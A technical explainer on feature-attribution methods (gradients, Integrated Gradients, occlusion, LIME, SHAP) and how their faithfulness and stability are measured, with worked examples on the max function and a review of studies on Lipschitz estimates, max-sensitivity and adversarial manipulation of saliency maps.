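# Measuring the stability and faithfulness of feature-attribution explanations

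## What a feature attribution claims and why it is hard to check

A feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each input feature a score, which is meant to show how much the feature contributed to the output and in which direction. A feature may be a symptom in a patient's record, a word in a review or a pixel in an image. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) give the example of a model that predicts flu, where sneezing and headache receive positive scores and the absence of fatigue receives a negative one. How far anyone can rely on such scores depends on their faithfulness, which is how accurately they describe the model's behaviour, and their stability, which is how little they change when the input changes slightly.

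The model is a function $f$ that takes an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ and returns one number, such as the probability of flu. (A model that chooses among several classes has one such function per class.) The attribution is a vector $\phi = (\phi_1, \dots, \phi_d)$ with one score per feature. An explainer is a procedure that computes $\phi$ from $f$ and $x$, usually after training and without altering the model.

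Engineers use attributions to catch models that make correct predictions for bad reasons. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts. Their explainer gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words with no bearing on either subject. The training data supported this finding, since "Posting" occurred in 22% of the examples and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. This count shows that the classifier could have relied on the word, but the attribution is the only evidence that it did. For pixels or laboratory values, such a count is often unavailable.

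### How the common explainers produce scores

The simplest explainer is the gradient, which scores feature $i$ by the partial derivative $\partial f/\partial x_i$ at $x$, the rate at which the output would change if that feature alone changed by a tiny amount. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman applied it to image classifiers in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), where one backward pass yields a score for every pixel.

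Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the feature's value, giving $x_i\,\partial f/\partial x_i$. In a linear model with weights $w_i$, this equals $w_i x_i$, which is what the feature adds to the sum. In other models, the product isn't guaranteed to equal the feature's contribution to the output.

Both explainers use the slope at one point, which can be uninformative. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, gives the example $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$ at $x = 1$. The output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to about 0.993 at $x = 1$, but the curve has flattened by then, so the gradient is only about 0.034.

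Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), averages the slope over a path instead. The user picks a baseline input $b$ to stand for the absence of information, such as a black image. The explainer then averages each partial derivative along the straight line from $b$ to $x$ and multiplies by the distance travelled:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(b + \alpha(x-b)\big)\,d\alpha.$$

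These scores add up to $f(x) - f(b)$, a property called completeness. In the flat-curve example, with $b = 0$, the single feature gets the full 0.993.

Occlusion scores a feature without using derivatives. It replaces the feature with a baseline value, such as zero or a grey patch in an image, runs the model again, and takes the drop in output as the score.

LIME, introduced by Ribeiro and colleagues, switches off many random combinations of features and records the model's output for each. It weights these samples by their closeness to $x$ and fits a linear model to them, usually with a cap on the number of features. The linear model's coefficients are the attribution scores.

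SHAP rests on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat features as players who join the team one at a time. A feature's score is the change in output when it joins, averaged over every possible order of joining:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

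Here $N$ is the set of all $d$ features and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in $S$ are present. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$ in a random ordering of the features. Most models cannot run with features missing, so $v(S)$ needs a definition. Lundberg and Lee use the expected output given the features in $S$, and a simpler choice is to replace the missing features with baseline values. An exact calculation needs $2^d$ values of $v$, so their Kernel SHAP method estimates the scores with a weighted linear fit much like LIME's. The weights are chosen so that a fit to all $2^d$ subsets would give the exact Shapley values.

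### A running example: the larger of two numbers

The function $f(x_1, x_2) = \max(x_1, x_2)$ returns the larger of its two inputs, and each explainer above is easy to apply to it by hand. The input $x = (1.01, 1.00)$ and its neighbour $x' = (1.00, 1.01)$ differ by 0.01 in each coordinate, and the output is 1.01 at both.

At $x$ the first number is larger, so a small change in it changes the output by the same amount, while a small change in the second has no effect. The gradient is therefore $(1, 0)$. At $x'$ the second number is larger, so the gradient is $(0, 1)$.

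For the Shapley value, let zero stand for an absent feature. Four outputs are then enough at $x$:

- neither feature present: $\max(0, 0) = 0$
- only the first: $\max(1.01, 0) = 1.01$
- only the second: $\max(0, 1.00) = 1.00$
- both: $\max(1.01, 1.00) = 1.01$

If the first feature joins first, it adds 1.01 and the second then adds nothing. If the second joins first, it adds 1.00 and the first adds the remaining 0.01. Averaging over the two orders gives

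$$\phi_1 = \frac{1.01 + 0.01}{2} = 0.51, \qquad \phi_2 = \frac{0 + 1.00}{2} = 0.50.$$

The scores add up to 1.01, as they should. At $x'$ the same arithmetic gives $(0.50, 0.51)$.

A deliberately bad explainer is a useful comparison to these. The constant explainer returns $(0.5, 0.5)$ for every input and every two-feature model, without running $f$.

| Explainer (baseline zero where it needs one) | Scores at $x$ | Scores at $x'$ |
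|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Gradient times input | (1.01, 0) | (0, 1.01) |
| Integrated Gradients | (1.01, 0) | (0, 1.01) |
| Occlusion | (0.01, 0) | (0, 0.01) |
| Shapley value | (0.51, 0.50) | (0.50, 0.51) |
| Constant | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |

LIME is missing from the table because its scores depend on how much more weight it gives to samples near $x$. Suppose it uses all four combinations of present and absent features, multiplies a sample's weight by a factor $a$ for each absent feature, and fits a linear model with a constant term. Its scores at $x$ are then $1.01 - 1/(1+a)$ and $1.00 - 1/(1+a)$. These equal the table's Shapley values when $a = 1$, where all samples count equally, and approach its occlusion scores as $a$ shrinks towards zero.

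### Why there is no correct attribution to compare with

A classifier's accuracy is easy to measure because the test data come with correct labels. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) note in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* that checking an attribution's relevance scores would require a reference "true" influence, which is rarely available.

The max function is fully transparent, yet the table shows four different answers from the five explainers that do consult the model, so the disagreement doesn't depend on the opacity of neural networks. The answers differ because the methods measure different things. The gradient measures the effect of a tiny change to one feature. Occlusion measures the effect of removing one feature while keeping the other, which barely changes the output here because the second number is nearly as large as the first. The Shapley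 value splits the whole output between the two numbers and gives the second credit for what it would have produced alone.

Camburu (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, makes the same point with a toy model of film reviews. The model returns 0.9 if the text contains "very good"; failing that, 0.7 if it contains "nice"; failing that, 0.6 if it contains "good"; and otherwise 0. For "The movie was good, it was actually nice" it returns 0.7. One defensible explanation names "nice" alone, since that word triggered the rule. Another gives "good" a share as well, because without "nice" the output would have dropped only to 0.6. The Shapley values are 0.4 for "nice" and 0.3 for "good". (On this sentence the toy model is a max function too, with inputs 0.7 and 0.6.)

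The two kinds of explanation can even rank the words differently. For "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good", the model returns 0.9. The smallest set of words that yields this output by itself is "very" and "good", which leaves out "nice". Yet the Shapley value of "nice" is 0.367, well above the 0.116 for "very". Camburu concludes that both are ground-truth explanations of different kinds, and that anyone judging an explainer must state which kind they want.

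The choice of baseline can change the attribution even when the method stays the same. Sarpong and Commey apply Integrated Gradients to $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the point $(1, 1)$. The scores are $(1/2, 1/2)$ from the baseline $(0, 0)$, but $(0, 1)$ from the baseline $(1, 0)$, because only the second feature changes along that path. Both results are correct. Differences between methods are also large on realistic models. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

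One response is to argue from axioms. *The Explanation Game* (2019) observes that several methods are justified this way because attributions are hard to evaluate empirically. Lundberg and Lee prove that, among explainers that fit a linear function of which features are present, only the Shapley value satisfies three conditions: the scores account for the full output, absent features score zero, and a feature's score does not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every combination. This result holds only once $v(S)$ is fixed. Different meanings of "absent" give different Shapley values, and the theorem does not determine which to use. Completeness alone also rules out little, since $(1.01, 0)$ and $(0.51, 0.50)$ both add up to 1.01.

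An attribution can still be wrong even where no single one is right. For the model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, the constant explainer would also return $(0.5, 0.5)$, giving half a point to a feature that the model ignores, which is wrong on any reading of "contributed". Attributions can therefore be tested indirectly, for example by removing features and comparing the effect on the output with the scores.

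### Faithfulness, plausibility and stability

People can easily mistake a convincing attribution for a correct one. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction. They worry about a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

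Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement of explanations should not be part of a test of faithfulness. People who already understood the model would not need the explanation, and people who don't can only judge whether it looks sensible. Better performance by users doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful either. They imagine an explainer that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn when to trust the model and make better decisions, even though the highlights misrepresent what the model used.

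The user study in the SHAP paper shows how hard it can be to tell plausibility from faithfulness. Lundberg and Lee asked crowd workers to divide the credit among three men who answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly and together earned $5, a payout set by the highest score. This is the max function again, and the Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0. The workers' answers agreed with SHAP much more closely than with the rival explainers. The workers understood the function, which meets part of Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to human judges. But people asked to divide credit among three men are likely to answer with what seems fair. Had they been asked whose score set the payout, they would naturally have named the first man alone, which matches the gradient's attribution. Jacovi and Goldberg list the SHAP paper among works that conflate plausibility with faithfulness, and the criticism seems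 fair for this experiment.

They also argue against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. An explanation simplifies the model, so a determined critic will always find some input where the explanation doesn't match the model. They propose asking instead how faithful an explainer is, for which models and on which inputs. This view and the distinction between faithfulness and plausibility are both still in use, for example in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026).

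One can assess stability without knowing anything about the model's reasoning, by comparing the explanations at two nearby inputs. Some researchers nonetheless treat it as a sign of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg trace this to an assumption behind several published tests, that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Under that assumption, an explainer that gives different explanations for similar inputs and outputs is unfaithful. The gradient of the max function fails this test when it is $(1, 0)$ at one point and $(0, 1)$ at a neighbour with the same output. Yet both gradients give the correct slope, since the function switches from one input to the other between the two points. A constant explainer, which gives the same explanation for every input, passes the test without using the model at all. So even if stability and faithfulness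 are related, neither can be used to measure the other.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola did much to establish stability and faithfulness as a pair of properties to measure. In their 2018 paper on self-explaining networks, which produce their own explanations as part of each prediction, they named three requirements for explanations in general: explicitness (the explanation is immediate and understandable), faithfulness (the relevance scores indicate true importance), and stability (similar inputs get consistent explanations). They judged explicitness by looking at examples and proposed numerical measures for the other two.

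The terminology is not settled. Many papers use "robustness" for what this report calls stability and "fidelity" for what it calls faithfulness. The LIME paper, for example, lists "local fidelity" as a requirement, meaning agreement with the model near the input in question. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used both "stability" and "robustness" in the same year. In a short workshop paper, *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018), they ran LIME and SHAP on two classifiers of synthetic two-dimensional data. The scores hardly changed between neighbouring points for a linear classifier but varied considerably for a two-layer neural network, where LIME and SHAP also often contradicted each other. Plots can show this variation in two dimensions but not in hundreds, so they proposed measuring it with the local Lipschitz estimate, which is the largest ratio, found near an input, of the change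 in the explanation to the change in the input.

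## Measuring how much an explanation changes when the input barely changes

Stability tests check whether an explanation changes when the input barely changes and the prediction stays the same. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, describe how such a change could mislead a doctor. Suppose a model classifies a pathology image as malignant, the attribution gives high scores to one region of the tissue, and the doctor takes a biopsy there. If an indistinguishable image gets the same diagnosis but high scores in another region, the doctor had little reason to choose the first region. Checking the model's accuracy would not reveal the problem, because both predictions are correct.

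In their workshop paper, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola give two reasons for wanting stability. First, an explanation that is valid around a point, and not only at it, should stay roughly constant nearby, whatever form it takes. Second, people may want to use the explanation to predict how the model treats similar inputs. A simplified model that stays the same throughout a small neighbourhood can stand in for the complex one there.

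Both reasons apply better to slopes than to contributions. A user can predict the effect of a small change in the input from a gradient or a set of LIME coefficients, but the prediction is only good where the slope is roughly constant. Gradient times input should change with the input. Even in a linear model, its scores $w_i x_i$ would be wrong if they stayed constant while $x_i$ changed. A sensible test therefore has to allow some change in the explanation and check whether it is out of proportion to the change in the input.

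### The local Lipschitz estimate

Calculus has a standard way to compare the two changes. Write $\phi(x)$ for the attribution at input $x$. The explainer is Lipschitz continuous with constant $L$ if

$$\|\phi(x) - \phi(x')\| \le L\,\|x - x'\|$$

for every pair of inputs, where the bars denote distance. Moving the input by some amount then never moves the explanation by more than $L$ times that amount.

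The usual definition covers all pairs, however far apart, but nobody expects a photograph of a dog and a photograph of a truck to have similar explanations. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore use a local version, which compares $x$ only with inputs within a radius $\epsilon$ and allows a different constant at each $x$. The local Lipschitz estimate is the largest ratio in that neighbourhood:

$$\hat L(x) = \max_{0<\|x'-x\|\le \epsilon} \frac{\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|_2}{\|x-x'\|_2}.$$

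The subscript 2 means ordinary Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences.

In this continuous form, $x'$ can be any point in the ball, including inputs that never occur. That makes little sense for categorical data, since a criminal charge is either a felony or a misdemeanour and cannot be 3% of the way from one to the other. For such cases they define a sample form, which takes the same maximum over real examples in a dataset $X$:

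$$\tilde L_X(x) = \max_{x'\in X,\; 0<\|x'-x\|\le \epsilon} \frac{\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|_2}{\|x-x'\|_2}.$$

The sample form needs no search, because a computer can check every pair. But it depends on how densely the data fill the neighbourhood. An input with no neighbour within $\epsilon$ gets no score, and the score of an input with one neighbour is the ratio for that single pair.

The function $\max(x_1, x_2)$ from the previous section shows how the ratio behaves. The inputs $x = (1.01, 1.00)$ and $x' = (1.00, 1.01)$ are $0.01\sqrt2 \approx 0.014$ apart. The gradient goes from $(1,0)$ to $(0,1)$, a distance of $\sqrt2$, so its ratio is 100. The Shapley values go from $(0.51, 0.50)$ to $(0.50, 0.51)$, exactly as far as the input moved, so their ratio is 1. The constant explainer gives the same explanation for both inputs, so its ratio is 0, the best possible score.

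| Explainer | Ratio for this pair | Ratio after scaling each attribution to length 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 100 | 100 |
| Gradient times input | 101 | 100 |
| Integrated Gradients | 101 | 100 |
| Occlusion | 1 | 100 |
| Shapley value | 1 | 1.4 |
| Constant | 0 | 0 |

The last column is there because the ratio depends on the size of the scores. Multiplying every score by ten would make an explainer look ten times less stable, although the user would learn nothing different from the explanation. Occlusion's scores flip from $(0.01, 0)$ to $(0, 0.01)$, which reverses which feature appears to matter as completely as the gradient does, but the raw ratio is only 1 because the scores are so small. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola treat the estimate as a relative measure with no ideal value and use it to compare explainers, but they do not mention rescaling the scores first.

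The table covers one pair of points, while $\hat L(x)$ uses the neighbour with the largest ratio. For the gradient at $x$, that neighbour lies just across the line $x_1 = x_2$, about 0.007 away, and gives a ratio close to 200. The ratio grows without limit as the starting point moves closer to the line. For Shapley values, no neighbour of $x$ gives a ratio above about 1.14.

### Searching for the worst neighbour

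Nobody can find the worst neighbour by hand for a neural network with hundreds of inputs. Most explainers also rule out a search that follows derivatives of the ratio, because they are not differentiable from end to end. Each evaluation is slow too, since one LIME explanation takes many runs of the network. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used Bayesian optimisation, which needs only the ratio's value at each point it tries. It fits a statistical model to the ratios found so far, then tries a new point where that model predicts a high ratio or its prediction is very uncertain.

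They set $\epsilon = 0.1$ and allowed 200 calls per input, or 40 for LIME and SHAP because these are slower. They searched a box instead of a ball because boxes are easier to search, and let every feature change by up to 0.1. This means $x'$ can be farther than $\epsilon$ from the original input. For a 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit, the corners of the box are at a Euclidean distance of 2.8 from the original image.

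The search computes every ratio from an actual pair of inputs, so the largest ratio it finds is a lower bound on the true maximum. The true maximum may be much larger, because a limited search can miss the worst neighbour. A high value therefore shows that the explainer is unstable at that input, but a low value may only reflect a weak search. LIME and SHAP had a fifth of the search budget, which on its own would tend to make them look more stable than they are.

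LIME's random sampling can also inflate the ratio, because two runs on the same input return different attribution scores. If the scores differ by 0.02 from sampling alone and the search compares inputs 0.001 apart, noise adds 20 to the ratio. A search for the largest ratio tends to select such pairs, so for LIME the result may not be a lower bound. Fixing the random seed or averaging many runs would help, but the workshop paper reports neither.

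The size of this noise depends on the data. In *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) ran LIME 100 times on each of six unchanged inputs from a synthetic dataset with eight features, and the three features it selected could differ between runs. But for one newsgroup post about encryption, LIME selected the same three words in every run. It was also consistent over 50 runs on a random forest that imitated COMPAS, a system that scores criminal defendants' risk of reoffending.

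### The 2018 experiments

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola began with standard tabular datasets from the public UCI repository. They trained a random forest on each and applied the continuous form to 200 test points (the caption of the results plot gives 100). A random forest has no useful gradients, so they could test only LIME and SHAP. In the Boston housing data, the search found two almost identical inputs with considerably different attributions.

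Random forests are an awkward choice for this test. Their output is constant within small regions and jumps at the boundaries, so two very close inputs can get different predictions, and a good explanation should then change too. The formula neither requires the prediction to stay the same nor divides by the change in the model's output, as some later measures do.

For the COMPAS data, whose features are categorical, they trained a logistic regression and used the sample form on about 600 test records. They then showed the explanations for the pair of defendants with the largest ratio. Both records are real, so the comparison doesn't rely on unrealistic inputs.

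The image experiments also tested the gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and layer-wise relevance propagation (a method that passes the output score backwards through the network, dividing it among the neurons at each layer). The first test added random noise to a digit from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The network's probability for the predicted class barely changed, but the explanations varied considerably, and those from LIME and occlusion were among the most unstable. The second test took 100 digits and searched for the small change to each that altered its explanation most. These changes affected every method, LIME most of all. LIME is particularly sensitive to small changes because it scores patches of neighbouring pixels and keeps only a few.

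Photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, were too big for repeated searches, so the researchers examined only a few. For a photograph of a bull mastiff, the network gave the correct breed a probability of 0.7308 on the original and 0.7307 on the perturbed version. The two photographs look almost the same to a person, but their gradient saliency maps, which display each pixel's score as an image, are very different. The measure was designed to find this kind of failure, where the explanation changes a lot while the input and the model's output barely change, though a single image cannot show how common it is.

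They concluded that most of the explainers were unstable, and that those that perturb the input and rerun the model were less stable than those that use gradients. The evidence that LIME is unstable on MNIST is fairly good, because random noise alone changed its explanations dramatically. The evidence for the general ranking is weaker, because the explainers differ in search budget, sampling noise and the scale of their scores.

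### Max-sensitivity and average sensitivity

A year later, Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed a simpler measure. Max-sensitivity is the largest change in the explanation within a radius $r$, without dividing by the distance:

$$S_{\max}(x, r) = \max_{\|x'-x\|\le r} \|\phi(x') - \phi(x)\|.$$

A bound links it to the local Lipschitz estimate. For any neighbour $x'$, the change in the explanation equals the ratio for that pair times the distance between the inputs. The ratio is at most $\hat L(x)$ and the distance is at most $r$. If both measures use the same neighbourhood and the same distance, it follows that

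$$S_{\max}(x, r) \le r\,\hat L(x).$$

An explainer with a small Lipschitz estimate therefore has small max-sensitivity, but the reverse can fail. At $x = (1.01, 1.00)$ with $r = 0.1$, the gradient of the max function has a max-sensitivity of $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$, whereas the bound is $0.1 \times 200 = 20$. The Lipschitz estimate is large because the gradient flips after a very short move, and max-sensitivity does not divide by the length of that move.

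Yeh and colleagues count this as an advantage. Most neural networks use the ReLU function, which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise, so they consist of linear pieces joined at kinks. (The max function is a simple example, since $\max(x_1,x_2) = x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$.) The gradient is constant on each piece and jumps at each kink, so the ratio can grow without limit near a kink. Max-sensitivity stays finite as long as the scores do, which makes it easier to estimate reliably, but its value can only be interpreted alongside the radius used to compute it.

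They scaled each attribution to length 1 and drew 50 random neighbours of each image, with every pixel within 0.1 of its original value. They kept the largest change in the attribution and averaged it over 50 images. With this scaling, two maps at right angles to each other are 1.41 apart. On ImageNet, gradient times input scored 1.16, which corresponds to an angle of about 71 degrees, and Integrated Gradients scored 0.93.

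Kernel SHAP was more stable than either gradient method, scoring 0.35 on MNIST against 0.56 for gradient times input and 0.47 for Integrated Gradients. The order was the same on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Based on the 2018 conclusion, we would expect the opposite, since Kernel SHAP perturbs the input. The two works used different measures and scaling, so neither refutes the other, but the claim that explainers of this kind are less stable seems better supported for LIME than for all of them.

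Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, defined an average version alongside the maximum:

$$S_{\text{avg}}(x, r) = \int_{\mathcal N_r(x)} D\big(\phi(x), \phi(z)\big)\, P_x(z)\, dz.$$

$D$ is a chosen distance between explanations, $P_x$ is a probability distribution centred on $x$, and $\mathcal N_r(x)$ contains the neighbours within $r$ that receive the same prediction as $x$. The same-prediction restriction matters for both of their measures because it excludes explanations that changed along with the predicted class. Yeh and colleagues' definition doesn't include it. In practice, researchers replace the integral with a mean over random samples. *Meta-evaluating stability measures* by Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024) does this and credits the average version to Yeh and colleagues.

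Average sensitivity can be low even when the explanation changes completely in a small part of the neighbourhood. If a gradient flips from $(1,0)$ to $(0,1)$ in 1% of the neighbourhood and is constant elsewhere, its average sensitivity is 0.014 but its max-sensitivity is 1.41. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) recommends reporting the maximum for this reason, especially where the stakes are high.

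### Random noise against deliberate search

According to *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (2024), researchers typically estimate max-sensitivity by drawing a fixed number of small random perturbations and keeping the largest change in the explanation. This sampling can miss the true maximum. In the example above, where the gradient flips in 1% of the neighbourhood, 50 random samples would miss the flip about 60% of the time, and ten about 90% of the time.

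Samples of this size are still in use. *FRInGe* (2026), which proposes a variant of Integrated Gradients, reports "Max Sensitivity" from ten random perturbations of up to 0.02 per feature, and states that this is not an exact worst-case bound. Its formula also divides by the size of the perturbation, so the quantity is a randomly sampled Lipschitz ratio. *DocXEval* (2026), a benchmark for models that read documents, also adds uniform random noise to each type of input and takes the largest or mean change. Values reported as "max-sensitivity" may therefore not be comparable.

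*SAFARI* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) measured how much random sampling misses by comparing it with a genetic algorithm. The algorithm starts from 1,000 random neighbours of an image and favours those whose explanations differ most while the predicted class stays the same. It mixes and mutates these to produce the next generation, repeating the process 500 times. Both methods used 500,000 samples per image, and the results are averages over 100 images.

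| Dataset | Max-sensitivity, random | Max-sensitivity, genetic search | Lipschitz ratio, random | Lipschitz ratio, genetic search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 15.2 | 36.1 | 2.8 | 13.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 38.5 | 328.1 | 40.2 | 314.9 |
| CelebA (faces) | 11.3 | 192.2 | 3.6 | 65.6 |

Even with ten thousand times as many samples as Yeh and colleagues used, random sampling found less than half of the max-sensitivity that the genetic search found on MNIST, and about 6% of it on CelebA. The real gaps may be wider, because the genetic search can also fall short of the true maximum. Huang and colleagues mistakenly say that the 2018 workshop paper used random sampling too. It used Bayesian optimisation, so the table does not show how far its estimates fell short.

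They also estimated how often a random neighbour has an inconsistent explanation, meaning one whose correlation with the original is below 0.4 even though the class stays the same. Averaged on a logarithmic scale over 100 images, the chance was about 2% on MNIST, 8 in a billion on CIFAR-10 and 4 in ten billion on CelebA. A few dozen random samples would therefore almost never include such a neighbour on CIFAR-10 or CelebA, while 50 samples on MNIST would include one more often than not.

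Ghorbani and colleagues had already compared random with directed perturbations on 512 correctly classified ImageNet images, using the gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT (a method that compares each neuron's activation with its value for a reference input). Their random baseline moved every pixel value up or down by a fixed amount. Their directed attacks took 300 small steps, each in the direction that most increased a chosen kind of change in the attribution:

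- The top-$k$ attack lowers the scores of the pixels that originally ranked highest.
- The mass-centre attack moves the centre of the saliency map as far as possible.
- The targeted attack concentrates the scores in a region chosen in advance.

In one example, the targeted attack moved the high scores from a trailer truck to the cloud above it, but the network still classified the image as a trailer truck.

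The top-$k$ and mass-centre attacks were far more effective than random noise, but the noise also changed many of the top-ranked pixels. When each pixel value was changed by 8, on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 255, the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels before and after overlapped by less than 30% on average for all three explainers. This does not contradict the tiny probabilities in *SAFARI*, because the tests measure different things. The top 1,000 pixels are about 2% of the image, and small changes can reshuffle them while the overall pattern survives. Ghorbani and colleagues note that random noise did not substantially change the global shape of the maps, whereas directed attacks did.

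The studies broadly agree that Integrated Gradients is relatively stable. Ghorbani and colleagues found it the hardest to attack of the three explainers they tested. It also scored better than gradient times input in Yeh and colleagues' results, and on MNIST Huang and colleagues ranked it with DeepLIFT above gradient times input and guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals. They attribute this to the use of a reference point, which they say avoids abrupt jumps in the gradient. Averaging along a path helps if the path crosses many kinks, but it doesn't guarantee stability. For the max function with a zero baseline, the whole path from $(0,0)$ to $(1.01, 1.00)$ stays on one side of the kink, so Integrated Gradients flips as completely as the plain gradient when the input crosses it.

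### Why gradients change when outputs do not

A small step $\delta$ changes the output by roughly $\nabla f \cdot \delta$, where $\nabla f$ is the gradient. If the step is perpendicular to the gradient, this term is zero and the output hardly changes. The gradient itself changes by roughly $H\delta$, where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. This change can be large even when the change in output is small.

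The function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 50x_2^2$ shows how the gradient can change much more than the output. Its gradient at $(0,0)$ is $(1, 0)$. Moving to $(0, 0.01)$ raises the output by only 0.005, but the gradient becomes $(1, 1)$, so the second feature goes from irrelevant to as important as the first. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, so there are 150,527 independent directions perpendicular to the gradient. If the network has strong curvature along just one of them, a small step in that direction can change the gradient substantially while barely changing the output.

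Yeh and colleagues show that the gradient's max-sensitivity is at most $Kr$ if the Hessian stretches no vector by more than a factor of $K$ anywhere within distance $r$ of $x$. This holds because the total change in the gradient is the sum of its changes along the straight path from $x$ to $x'$, and each segment of the path contributes at most $K$ times its length. The bound does not apply to ReLU networks, because all their curvature is at the kinks, where the Hessian does not exist.

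Ghorbani and colleagues use the Hessian to explain why directed perturbations change an explanation more than random ones do. They take the simplest nonlinear model, $f(x) = g(w\cdot x)$, where $w$ is a vector of weights and $g$ is a curved function. A perturbation $\delta$ changes each gradient score by a fraction $(w\cdot\delta)\,g''/g'$. If every feature moves by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, all the contributions to $w\cdot\delta$ add up, whereas with random signs they mostly cancel. With $d$ weights of equal size, the directed perturbation changes the scores about $\sqrt d$ times as much as a typical random one, or nearly 390 times as much for the colour image above.

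This model explains the effect of dimension but not changes in the pattern of scores, because all its scores grow or shrink by the same fraction and their ranking stays the same. Another limitation is that the direction of perturbation that changes the scores most is also the one that changes the output most. Ghorbani and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and show that the two directions can differ in a two-layer network. They also measured the angle between the two directions for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and concluded that they can be orthogonal.

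Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed how much freedom these directions give an attacker. Instead of merely disrupting an explanation, they tried to replace it with one of their choice. Given a target map $\phi^t$, they searched for an image $x'$ close to the original $x$ that minimised

$$\|\phi(x') - \phi^t\|^2 + \gamma\,\|f(x') - f(x)\|^2.$$

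The first term moves the explanation towards the target, and the second, with weight $\gamma$, penalizes changes in the network's output. Here $f$ returns the outputs for all classes, so the penalty covers the whole prediction and not just the winning label.

The attack was tested on six explainers: the gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and three methods that use modified rules to pass scores back through the network. For each explainer, 100 ImageNet images classified by VGG-16, a standard network, were altered slightly so that each image's explanation would resemble that of another randomly chosen image. The manipulated explanations closely resembled their targets for all six explainers. In one example, a picture of a dog received the saliency map of a cat. No image changed class, and the median change in the output was around 0.001. Comparable attacks worked on three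 other networks and on CIFAR-10. LIME and SHAP weren't tested, so the experiment doesn't show whether explainers that rerun the model on perturbed inputs can be manipulated in this way.

Their theory concerns the gradient. All inputs that give the same output form a surface, like a contour line on a map, and the gradient is always perpendicular to it. As the input moves along this surface, the output stays constant, but the gradient turns as the surface bends. Curvature measures how much the gradient turns per unit of distance, so the more sharply the surface curves, the less stable the gradient is.

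Both inputs of the running example lie on the contour $\max(x_1, x_2) = 1.01$, which consists of a vertical line and a horizontal line that meet in a corner at $(1.01, 1.01)$. The input $(1.01, 1.00)$ is on the vertical line, whose perpendicular is $(1,0)$, and $(1.00, 1.01)$ is on the horizontal line, whose perpendicular is $(0,1)$. The perpendicular changes direction only at the corner, where the curvature is infinite.

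To get a finite bound, Dombrowski and colleagues replace ReLU with softplus, $\frac{1}{\beta}\log(1+e^{\beta z})$, which rounds off the kink. A large $\beta$ gives a sharp bend close to ReLU, and a small one gives a gentle curve. Let $n(x)$ be the gradient scaled to length 1. For two nearby points $p$ and $q$ on the same surface, provided the gradient does not shrink towards zero between them, they prove that

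$$\|n(p) - n(q)\| \le |\lambda_{\max}|\, d(p,q) \le \beta C\, d(p,q),$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the greatest curvature in the neighbourhood, $C$ depends on the network's weights, and $d(p,q)$ is the length of the shortest path between the points along the surface. That path can be much longer than the straight line, which is one reason why close inputs can have very different gradients. In the running example it goes round the corner and measures 0.02, against 0.014 in a straight line.

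Replacing ReLU with softplus in the formula for the max function shows the role of $\beta$. For the same two inputs, the gradient's ratio is then 0.5 at $\beta = 1$, 46 at $\beta = 100$ and almost exactly 100 at $\beta = 1000$. The bound thus suggests smoothing the explanation as a remedy, though at $\beta = 1$ the gradient belongs to a noticeably different function from the one the user asked about.

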